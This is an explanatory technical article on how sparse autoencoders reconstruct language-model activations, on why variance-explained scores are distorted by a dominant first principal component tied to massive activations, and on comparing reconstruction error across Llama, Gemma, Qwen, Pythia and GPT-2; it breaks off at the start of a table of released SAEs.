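# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders across model families, and its effect on feature-based measurements

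## How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many match something a person can name, such as a language or a writing style. In practice the sum never reproduces the activation exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error, which researchers miss when they study a model only through its features.

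*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, was one of the early papers to apply the method to language models. The method was appealing partly for practical reasons, because an SAE needs only unlabelled activations and takes orders of magnitude less compute to train than the language model itself.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. At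 any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the stream.

An activation, written x from here on, is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and the layers' weight matrices with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so a single number in x has in principle no special meaning.

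SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a fixed direction, and the overlap between directions does little harm because only a few concepts are active on any one input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) summarise the hypothesis in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and add that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

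### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and adds a bias a, which gives one score for each feature in the dictionary. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that survive are the feature strengths f, none of them negative. Finally the decoder multiplies the strengths by a second matrix D and adds a bias b:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

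The columns d₁, d₂, … of D are the feature directions. They lie in the same space as the activation and usually have length one. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. Subtracting it from the activation leaves the error term, ε = x − x̂, and so

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

This identity holds for every SAE, good or bad, because it is the definition of ε rearranged. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses it to write GPT-2's residual stream as a sum of features from all the upstream SAEs, plus one error term per SAE. Without the error terms, the sum would only approximate the residual stream.

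An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, which is normally far larger than the dimension of the activation. Its L0 is the average number of features active per token. An SAE with a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 50 uses about 0.15% of its features per token on average.

### A worked example

In this example, the activation has three numbers, x = (3, 1, 2), and the dictionary has four features. Both biases are zero. The encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with x, and the sparsity rule keeps the two largest scores.

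| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76). The error term is (3, 1, 2) − (3, 1.32, 1.76) = (0, −0.32, 0.24). Its squared length is 0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16, against 14 for the activation itself. (Averaged over many tokens and divided by the variance of the activations, this squared length becomes the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, the usual accuracy score.)

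Feature 3 points along the coordinate that comes out too small, but its strength is zero because the sparsity rule allows only two active features. If all three could be active, strengths of 3, 5/3 and 2/3 on features 1, 2 and 3 would rebuild the activation exactly. The dictionary therefore contains the features needed for an exact reconstruction, and the error comes from the sparsity rule.

### Accuracy against sparsity

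Most SAEs learn by minimising a loss with two parts, averaged over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part of the training loss is the squared length of the error term. The second is a penalty S for using many features, weighted by λ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes accuracy and sparsity as "naturally in tension" because, for a given training method and width, using fewer features typically makes the reconstruction less accurate.

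For the toy activation, the best reconstruction has a squared error of 5 with one feature, 0.16 with two, and zero with three. Suppose the penalty adds λ to the loss for each active feature. Adding the third feature then lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.16. For any λ between 0.16 and 4.84, the two-feature reconstruction has the lowest total loss, even though it leaves an error of 0.16.

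A sparse autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error without finding any structure in the activations, so a lower error is not always better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with features packed densely in every direction could rebuild any activation perfectly from one feature. Reconstruction also becomes trivial if about as many features can be active as the activation has dimensions. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing errors across widths, since a wider dictionary loosens the bottleneck and makes a low error easier to reach. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without the autoencoder's width and L0.

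### Three sparsity rules

Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and an L1 penalty, which makes S(f) the sum of the feature strengths. Training also has to hold the feature directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

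The L1 penalty penalizes how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. This causes shrinkage, where feature strengths, and therefore reconstructions, are too small. In the simplest example from the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, there is one feature with a true strength of 1, and the penalty's weight, λ, is also 1. If the SAE gives the feature strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2. The SAE therefore recovers only half the feature's strength, even though it could have reconstructed it perfectly. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey show that, in general, the penalty reduces each strength by a constant amount. Strong features therefore lose only a small proportion of their strength, while features weaker than the constant are set to zero.

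In the toy example, with λ = 1 and only features 1 and 2 able to fire, the strengths drop from 3 and 2.2 to 2.5 and 1.7. The reconstruction becomes (2.5, 1.02, 1.36) and the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.66.

Length is a poor test for shrinkage because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the activation on average, even when it is unbiased. In the toy example, the unshrunk reconstruction has a squared length of 13.84, against 14 for the activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measure shrinkage with γ, defined so that multiplying the reconstructions by 1/γ minimises the error. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and one that shrinks its reconstructions has γ below 1. The L1 penalty lowers γ from 1 to about 0.81 in the toy example. To test whether correcting the feature strengths is enough, the researchers froze an SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each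 feature. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the advantage of their own design, the Gated SAE, which computes which features fire separately from how strongly they fire. The L1 penalty therefore seems to damage the learned directions as well.

TopK, the rule from the worked example, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty to cause shrinkage, and the researcher picks L0 in advance. Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK to language-model SAEs, checked for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and recomputing the best strengths for the features already active. On average, the strengths rose in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones. TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complex the token's activation is.

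JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain why this works better than plain ReLU using the example of a feature whose score is often slightly positive when the feature is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would block them but would also weaken every true positive, whereas a threshold blocks the false positives without weakening the true ones. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no slope that training can use, so the method substitutes an estimated slope in a narrow window around each threshold. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

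### Measuring a model through its features

A feature-based measurement is any quantity computed from feature strengths or directions instead of from the activation itself. A common example is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the model's internals. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, trained a probe on each single feature for each task, and kept the best probe for each task. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin and colleagues, uses a k-sparse probe, which first selects the k features that classify best together and then fits a linear classifier to those alone. Neither kind of probe uses the error term.

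Researchers also measure a feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which its strength is above zero. In a JumpReLU or TopK dictionary, a few features fire on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that these made up fewer than 0.06% of the features at a width of 131,000. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses feature counts to compare tests of model ability. It records which features are active at the last token of each question and treats the combined set as a fingerprint of the test. A test is redundant if many of its questions activate the same features.

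An ablation removes a feature to measure how the model's output changes. Two ways of doing this treat the error term differently. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, set the feature's strength to zero inside the reconstruction and compare the model's prediction loss with its loss on the full reconstruction, so the error term is missing from both runs. (Replacing the original activation with the full reconstruction already raises the loss, and this increase is called the splice cost.) *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) instead subtracts the feature's contribution from the original activation, which leaves the error term in place. For feature 2 of the toy example, the later layers would receive (3, 0, 0) with Delisle and Tan's method and (3, −0.32, 0.24) with subtraction.

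Comparing two models requires deciding what counts as the same feature. When two dictionaries describe the same activations, Delisle and Tan call a feature shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other dictionary. The sharing rate is the fraction of features that are shared. This test cannot be used between Llama and Gemma, because their directions lie in different spaces. One can still run both models on the same questions and compare, for example, how many features fire. But each count depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so a difference between the counts could come from either.

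### The public suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports using over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Many studies therefore rely on dictionaries that a few large groups have released. *Gemma Scope* covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covers one Llama model, and *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models.

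| Suite | Models | Layers | Residual-stream widths | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, several L0 levels |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | 16K and 256K; also 64K and 1M at four depths | JumpReLU, target L0 from 10 to 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32K and 128K | TopK in training, then JumpReLU |
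| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32K to 128K | TopK, k = 50 or 100 |

The table omits some differences within and between these releases. In Gemma Scope, only two widths per model cover every layer (16K and 65K for the 2B model, 16K and 131K for the 9B), and the widest dictionaries cover three layers each. Llama Scope trains with k features active on every token, then replaces that rule with a threshold that keeps k features active on average. In Qwen-Scope's two mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network, the 32K dictionaries come only with k = 50 and the 128K ones only with k = 100, so comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

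The suites also differ in the kind of model they cover. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope mostly use base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Gemma Scope 2 has a version of each SAE for the instruction-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues start training each of these from the base-model SAE so that researchers can compare the two directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and 4B models and for some layers of the 8B.

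The training data also differ. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, while Alibaba Cloud reports 0.5 billion for Qwen-Scope. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Qwen-Scope excludes activations of extreme length, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B occur mostly at the first token.

The table lists no suite of this kind for Pythia or GPT-2, two older families of small open models, although Gao and colleagues released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for ten models from GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and these come closest to a common basis for comparing families. All use TopK with k = 64, have a width of four times the activation's dimension, and were trained on middle-layer activations from the same collection of Wikipedia text.

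## Variance explained and the direction that can dominate it

Comparing models requires both a shared training set-up, like Delisle and Tan's, and a measure of error that means the same thing in every model. The usual measures often fail the second requirement because a single direction in the residual stream can hold almost all of the variance.

### Measures of error

Mean squared error is the squared length of the error term, averaged over tokens, so it depends on the scale of the activations. If every number in a model's residual stream were ten times larger, an equally good reconstruction would have a mean squared error a hundred times larger. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the magnitude of the residual stream varies drastically between models and between layers, and they rescale every activation to a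 standard length before training. Without a correction like this, ranking models by raw error can put them in the wrong order. On ordinary tokens, excluding the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan's SAEs have a mean squared error of 385 in Pythia-1.4B and 576 in GPT-2. But the Pythia reconstruction is worse, because its error is about 23% of the variance, compared with 14% in GPT-2.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) makes this correction by dividing by the variance:

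FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. An SAE that outputs the average activation for every token would have an FVU of 1, and worse reconstructions have an FVU above 1. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

Researchers also use other formulas under the same name. Chaudhry and colleagues and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replace the numerator with the variance of the error, summed over dimensions. Variance ignores constant offsets, so a reconstruction that was wrong by the same vector on every token would still score 100%. Some evaluation code instead computes the ratio for each token and averages the ratios. For example, suppose one token in a large sample has a squared distance from the average of 10,000 and a squared error of 1, and another has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. For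 these two tokens, dividing the summed errors by the summed distances gives 0.0003, while averaging the two ratios gives 0.25. The formulas differ most when a few tokens lie very far from the rest, which is common in language models.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between x and x̂, averaged over tokens. It ignores length, so it misses shrinkage. In the earlier toy example, the L1 penalty roughly quadrupled the squared error but left the cosine at 0.994. Cosine similarity also gives every token equal weight, whereas FVU gives most weight to tokens far from the average, so the two can rank SAEs differently. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) evaluates SAEs on image models, some of which have outlier tokens with very long vectors. The SAE for DINOv2-B has a better FVU than the one for DeiT3-S (0.039 against 0.123) but a worse cosine similarity (0.911 against 0.941). On DINOv2-B's outlier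 tokens alone, FVU is 0.001 and cosine similarity is 0.999. These few, almost perfect reconstructions probably account for much of its good overall FVU.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few numbers in a few residual-stream vectors are thousands of times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call each of these numbers a massive activation. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only at the first token. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also appear at other punctuation and at words that carry little meaning, such as "of". Their size also varies by model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large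 Language Models* (2026) gives values of about 400 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, while LLaMA2-70B has some above 15,000.

These values barely change with the input, yet the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged. The researchers concluded that massive activations work like a constant bias. Attention heads in later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens with these activations, and researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

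A model's massive activations lie close to a single line in the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the affected dimensions jump together in nearly fixed ratios. In Llama 2 7B, an early feed-forward block causes the jump. Its output in each of these dimensions grows with the square of the input's component along the same direction, so an input that lines up with that direction triggers all of them at once. In Qwen2.5-7B, the jump occurs in the fourth and fifth of 28 layers. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the large values stay there until the last two layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds an abrupt jump at one layer, after which the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

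This direction usually becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. A few tokens can cause this because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose 1.4% of tokens lie 3,000 units from the rest along one direction, and the variance in all other directions totals 4,000 (numbers chosen to resemble GPT-2). The variance along the first direction is then 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or about 124,000, which is 97% of the total.

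Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance, written w₁, ranges from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B in the middle layers of their ten models. This share also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, it is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the same model it never exceeds about 5%, so the dominance of PC1 comes from training.

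### Splitting the score along PC1

Delisle and Tan split FVU into a part due to PC1 and a part due to everything else. Let v be the vector of length one along PC1. Any error term is the sum of a piece along v and a piece at right angles to v, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two pieces add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for x − x̄, the distance of an activation from the average. Averaging over tokens gives four numbers: the squared error along PC1 (E₁) and outside it (E₂), and the variance along PC1 (V₁) and outside it (V₂). The ordinary FVU is

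total FVU = (E₁ + E₂) ÷ (V₁ + V₂)

Separating the two errors, and multiplying and dividing each by its own variance, gives

total FVU = [V₁ ÷ (V₁ + V₂)] × [E₁ ÷ V₁] + [V₂ ÷ (V₁ + V₂)] × [E₂ ÷ V₂]

The first bracket is w₁, PC1's share of the variance, and the third is 1 − w₁. The second and fourth are FVUs in their own right, one computed along PC1 and the other outside it. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 content variance and its FVU content FVU:

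total FVU = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × content FVU

This equation is exact. The total is a weighted average of two scores, so content FVU hardly affects it when w₁ is close to 1.

In practice, SAEs trained on all tokens rebuild PC1 very well, since a small relative error there would add a great deal to the training loss. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. Setting that term to zero gives a shortcut, which matched their measurements to within 0.2%:

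content FVU ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance, w₁ | 99.888% | 69.3% |
| Total FVU | 0.00037 | 0.067 |
| 1 ÷ (1 − w₁) | 893 | 3.3 |
| Content FVU | 0.330 | 0.217 |

For Qwen, 1 − w₁ is 0.00112, so content FVU is 0.00037 ÷ 0.00112, or 0.33. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1. Qwen's reconstruction looks 180 times more accurate than Gemma's by total FVU, but its error is about one and a half times as large by content FVU. The two SAEs have the same width and sparsity, so those can't explain the difference.

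The shortcut is inaccurate when an SAE reconstructs PC1 poorly. Delisle and Tan tested a Qwen-Scope SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B on all tokens, although the SAE's training data had excluded activations with extreme norms. PC1 held 99.71% of the variance, and total FVU was 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the mean activation. The shortcut would put content FVU at about 350, but the measured value was 178 because about half of the error lay along PC1.

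### Context length and choice of tokens

Because a few tokens can produce most of the variance, total FVU depends heavily on how many ordinary tokens the evaluation includes with them. Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts cut to three different lengths:

| Tokens per context | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
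| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU rises fivefold, although the SAE is the same and its content FVU improves slightly. Two teams testing this SAE at different context lengths could easily conclude that their SAEs differed greatly in quality.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a theorem that helps explain the change. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors in the text. One direction must then hold at least M ÷ (M + R) of the total squared length, and more if the other vectors partly align with the first. As a text gets longer, M stays the same and R grows, so this minimum falls. The theorem measures squared length from zero instead of from the average activation, but the same reasoning roughly predicts the figures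 for Pythia-160M. At 128 tokens, PC1 holds about seven times as much variance as all other directions together. If each context has a fixed number of massive activations, a context sixteen times as long reduces that ratio to about 0.44, which would give PC1 a share of 31%, compared with the measured 33%.

Many researchers deal with the problem by leaving out the first token. Whether that works depends on the model and on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers add a special marker at the start of every text. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share with different tokens left out, on texts of up to 128 tokens:

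| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

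Leaving out the first token nearly removes the dominance of PC1 in GPT-2, and in Llama when the tokenizer adds its usual start marker. Without that marker, leaving out the first token has little effect in Llama, perhaps because other tokens then take over the marker's role. It also has very little effect in Qwen and Pythia, whose massive activations also occur later in the text. Llama's total FVU, measured with the start marker present but the first token left out, is therefore close to its content FVU, while Qwen's total FVU measured the same way still depends almost entirely on PC1.

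Filtering by length works better for Qwen3-8B. For a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 18, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. PC1's share fell from 99% to 2.5%, and content FVU fell from 20.8 to 0.34, but total FVU rose from 0.23 to 0.33. Judged by total FVU alone, the SAE would seem to do better with the extreme tokens included, even though its content FVU was about sixty times higher with them. The choice of cutoff can also affect the result. At layer 30, total FVU was 0.28 with a cutoff of ten times the median length, but 0.07 with a cutoff of twenty times, which removed no tokens.

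Scaling also affects the score. Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs work on activations that are centred and rescaled to a standard length. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan find that content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU when they measure the error on the rescaled activations, and 10.9 times when they measure it on the original ones.

A good overall score can also hide poor results on a large group of tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one that scores features by cosine, and the two explain the same share of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, the standard SAE's variance explained is far below zero when the variance is computed within that quarter. The overall score doesn't show this because the long vectors differ much less from each other than from the rest.

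### Is it fair to leave out PC1?

The model's predictions depend on PC1, even though the name "content FVU" suggests that PC1 has no content. Delisle and Tan deleted PC1 from the residual stream by setting each activation's component along it to the overall average. Cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.76 to 3.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Deleting a random direction made almost no difference. A reconstruction that lost PC1 would therefore be a poor replacement for the activation, even if its content FVU were low.

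A second experiment supports leaving PC1 out, at least for some models. Delisle and Tan used the average for tokens at the same position in the text instead of the overall average. This brought the loss back to its original value in Llama and to within 0.004 of it in GPT-2 and both Gemma models. In those models, the part of PC1 that later layers depend on is nearly constant at each position, so an SAE deserves little credit for reproducing it. In Qwen, the loss fell only to 4.44, and in Pythia-6.9B the position average reversed only about a quarter of the increase in loss. This is probably because the text determines which tokens carry massive activations in these two models, so their positions vary.

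PC1 also has little to do with the topics and sentiments that researchers usually look for with an SAE. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 38–40% with PC1 alone, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing, and 79–86% with the full activation. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. PC1 predicts some other quantities better. In Llama, PC1 alone predicts 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token is, compared with 19% for all the other directions together. Part of this may reflect the first token, after which the next token is unusually hard to guess.

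Content FVU is therefore the fairer score for how well the features describe a text, but total FVU is still needed to check that the SAE has not lost PC1. Testing only on ordinary tokens can miss this failure. Delisle and Tan trained one set of GPT-2 SAEs without the tokens with very long vectors. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs were about as accurate as the standard ones, with a content FVU of 0.134 against 0.136. On all tokens, their total FVU was 3.5 instead of 0.004, and putting their reconstructions into the model gave a loss of 5.32 instead of 4.11.

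Removing PC1 does not remove the extreme tokens' influence either, because their vectors also differ from the rest in other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the longest vectors have a squared error outside PC1 of about 21,000, compared with 1,170 for the rest, and they produce about a quarter of the content error. In a separate test on validation text, Qwen's content FVU was 0.32 on all tokens and 0.28 when Delisle and Tan excluded the very long vectors. Gemma-2-2B's was 0.20 both times, so about a third of the gap between the two models came from those tokens.

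## Reconstruction error in Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 compared

Delisle and Tan compared the families in two ways. They trained one kind of SAE on every model, and they scored SAEs that other groups had released on the same Wikipedia text. The first method is the better test of the models themselves, but most users work with the released SAEs.

### One recipe for nine models

The shared recipe uses TopK SAEs with 64 active features and a width of four times the hidden size (the number of entries in an activation) to reconstruct middle-layer activations. Delisle and Tan trained three or five SAEs per model from different random starting points and averaged their scores on 200,000 tokens of held-out text. The last column gives the results when they removed PC1 from each activation before passing it to the SAE and added it back afterwards.

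| Model | Hidden size | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, PC1 handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
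| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |

Because total FVU mostly reflects PC1's share of the variance, content FVU is the figure to compare.

Random variation in training is too small to explain the differences between models. The standard deviation of content FVU between copies was at most 0.0003 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 0.008 in Qwen. The test passages and minor training settings matter more. For GPT-2, the same basic recipe gave an FVU of 0.137 on a small validation set and 0.149 in a repeat with ten starting points, slightly different settings and other passages. Gaps of around 0.01, such as those between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M or between the two Gemma models, are therefore too small to support a ranking.

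### Error rises with hidden size

Pythia is the only family with enough sizes here to show the effect of scale. Across its four models, content FVU rises roughly linearly with the log of hidden size, by about 0.057 per doubling. This is probably because L0 stays at 64 while hidden size grows, so Pythia-70M has one active feature for every eight dimensions and Pythia-6.9B has one for every 64. The dictionary also grows, from 2,048 to 16,384 features, which should lower the error, so the effect of hidden size alone is probably larger than 0.057 per doubling. The larger models also have more layers and predict text better, and either could make their activations harder to reconstruct.

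A fair comparison between families therefore has to account for size. The next table compares each model with a Pythia model of the same hidden size. Where none exists, the Pythia figure is linearly interpolated between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, using the logarithm of hidden size.

| Model | Content FVU | Pythia at the same hidden size | Difference | Difference, PC1 handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
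| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.149 | −5% | −6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 | 0.236 | −12% | −11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.273 | −20% | −20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 | 0.284 | −10% | −13% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.330 | 0.273 | +21% | −19% |

GPT-2's error is low mostly because the model is small, since the Pythia model of the same size does almost as well. Size could also explain most of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which are about equally far below the Pythia line. But Gemma-2-9B's hidden size is 56% larger than Gemma-2-2B's, and its error is only 4% higher. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that error may grow more slowly with size in Gemma than in Pythia. If so, a size correction based on Pythia is only approximate for other families.

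### Why Qwen has the highest error

Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B can be compared without correcting for size, because they have the same hidden size and both SAEs reconstruct activations from a layer halfway through the model. When Delisle and Tan handled PC1 separately, content FVU fell from 0.330 to 0.218 in Qwen and from 0.217 to 0.215 in Gemma, which closed about 98% of the gap between the two models.

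The change is so large because Qwen's standard SAE uses many of its features to rebuild PC1, which leaves fewer for everything else. On the 1.9% of tokens with the longest vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along PC1. The same happens on the longest vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. But in Qwen, 27 such features were also active on the average ordinary token, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B.

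Handling PC1 separately cut Qwen's squared error outside PC1 by 88% on the longest vectors and by 15% on ordinary tokens. The longest vectors accounted for two-thirds of the total improvement. Storing PC1's strength as an extra number gives the SAE a slightly larger budget, but Qwen kept 99.4% of the gain when Delisle and Tan repeated the test with 63 features instead of 64.

The near-tie between Qwen and Gemma-2-9B may depend on which tokens the test includes. On a smaller validation text, Qwen's content FVU with PC1 handled separately was 0.202 on all tokens but 0.236 on ordinary tokens alone. The longest vectors also vary a lot outside PC1, and the SAE reconstructs that variation well once PC1 is handled separately, which lowers the FVU on all tokens. Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.195 on both sets of tokens. Delisle and Tan did not run this test on Gemma-2-9B, so Qwen may still have a somewhat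 higher error than Gemma-2-9B on ordinary tokens.

How researchers prepare the activations before training also affects Qwen's error much more than the other models' errors. Delisle and Tan tried several methods on four models and undid the preparation before measuring the error. One method centres each activation and rescales it to a standard length. Another, whitening, rescales directions to make their variances closer to equal.

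| Preparation (content FVU) | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.221 | 0.323 |
| Every activation rescaled to one length | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.474 |
| PC1 handled separately, 63 features | 0.134 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.202 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.196 |

The scores of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1.4B change by no more than about 0.005, while Qwen's ranges from 0.196 to 0.474. Qwen's error is slightly lower than Gemma-2-2B's with whitening, but more than twice as high when every activation is rescaled to the same length. The rescaling probably raises Qwen's error because the training loss then gives extreme tokens no more weight than others, and undoing the rescaling multiplies their errors back up. Using the same recipe for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since a recipe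 can suit one model and not another.

### Released SAEs on one text

Delisle and Tan tested the released SAEs on WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens. They left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, following the conventions of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope, the table gives scores on all tokens and scores that exclude vectors more than five times the median length. The selection below covers an early, middle and late layer of each model. L0 is the number of active features on this text, except for Qwen-Scope, where it is the k set in training.

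| Model and suite | Layer | Width | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
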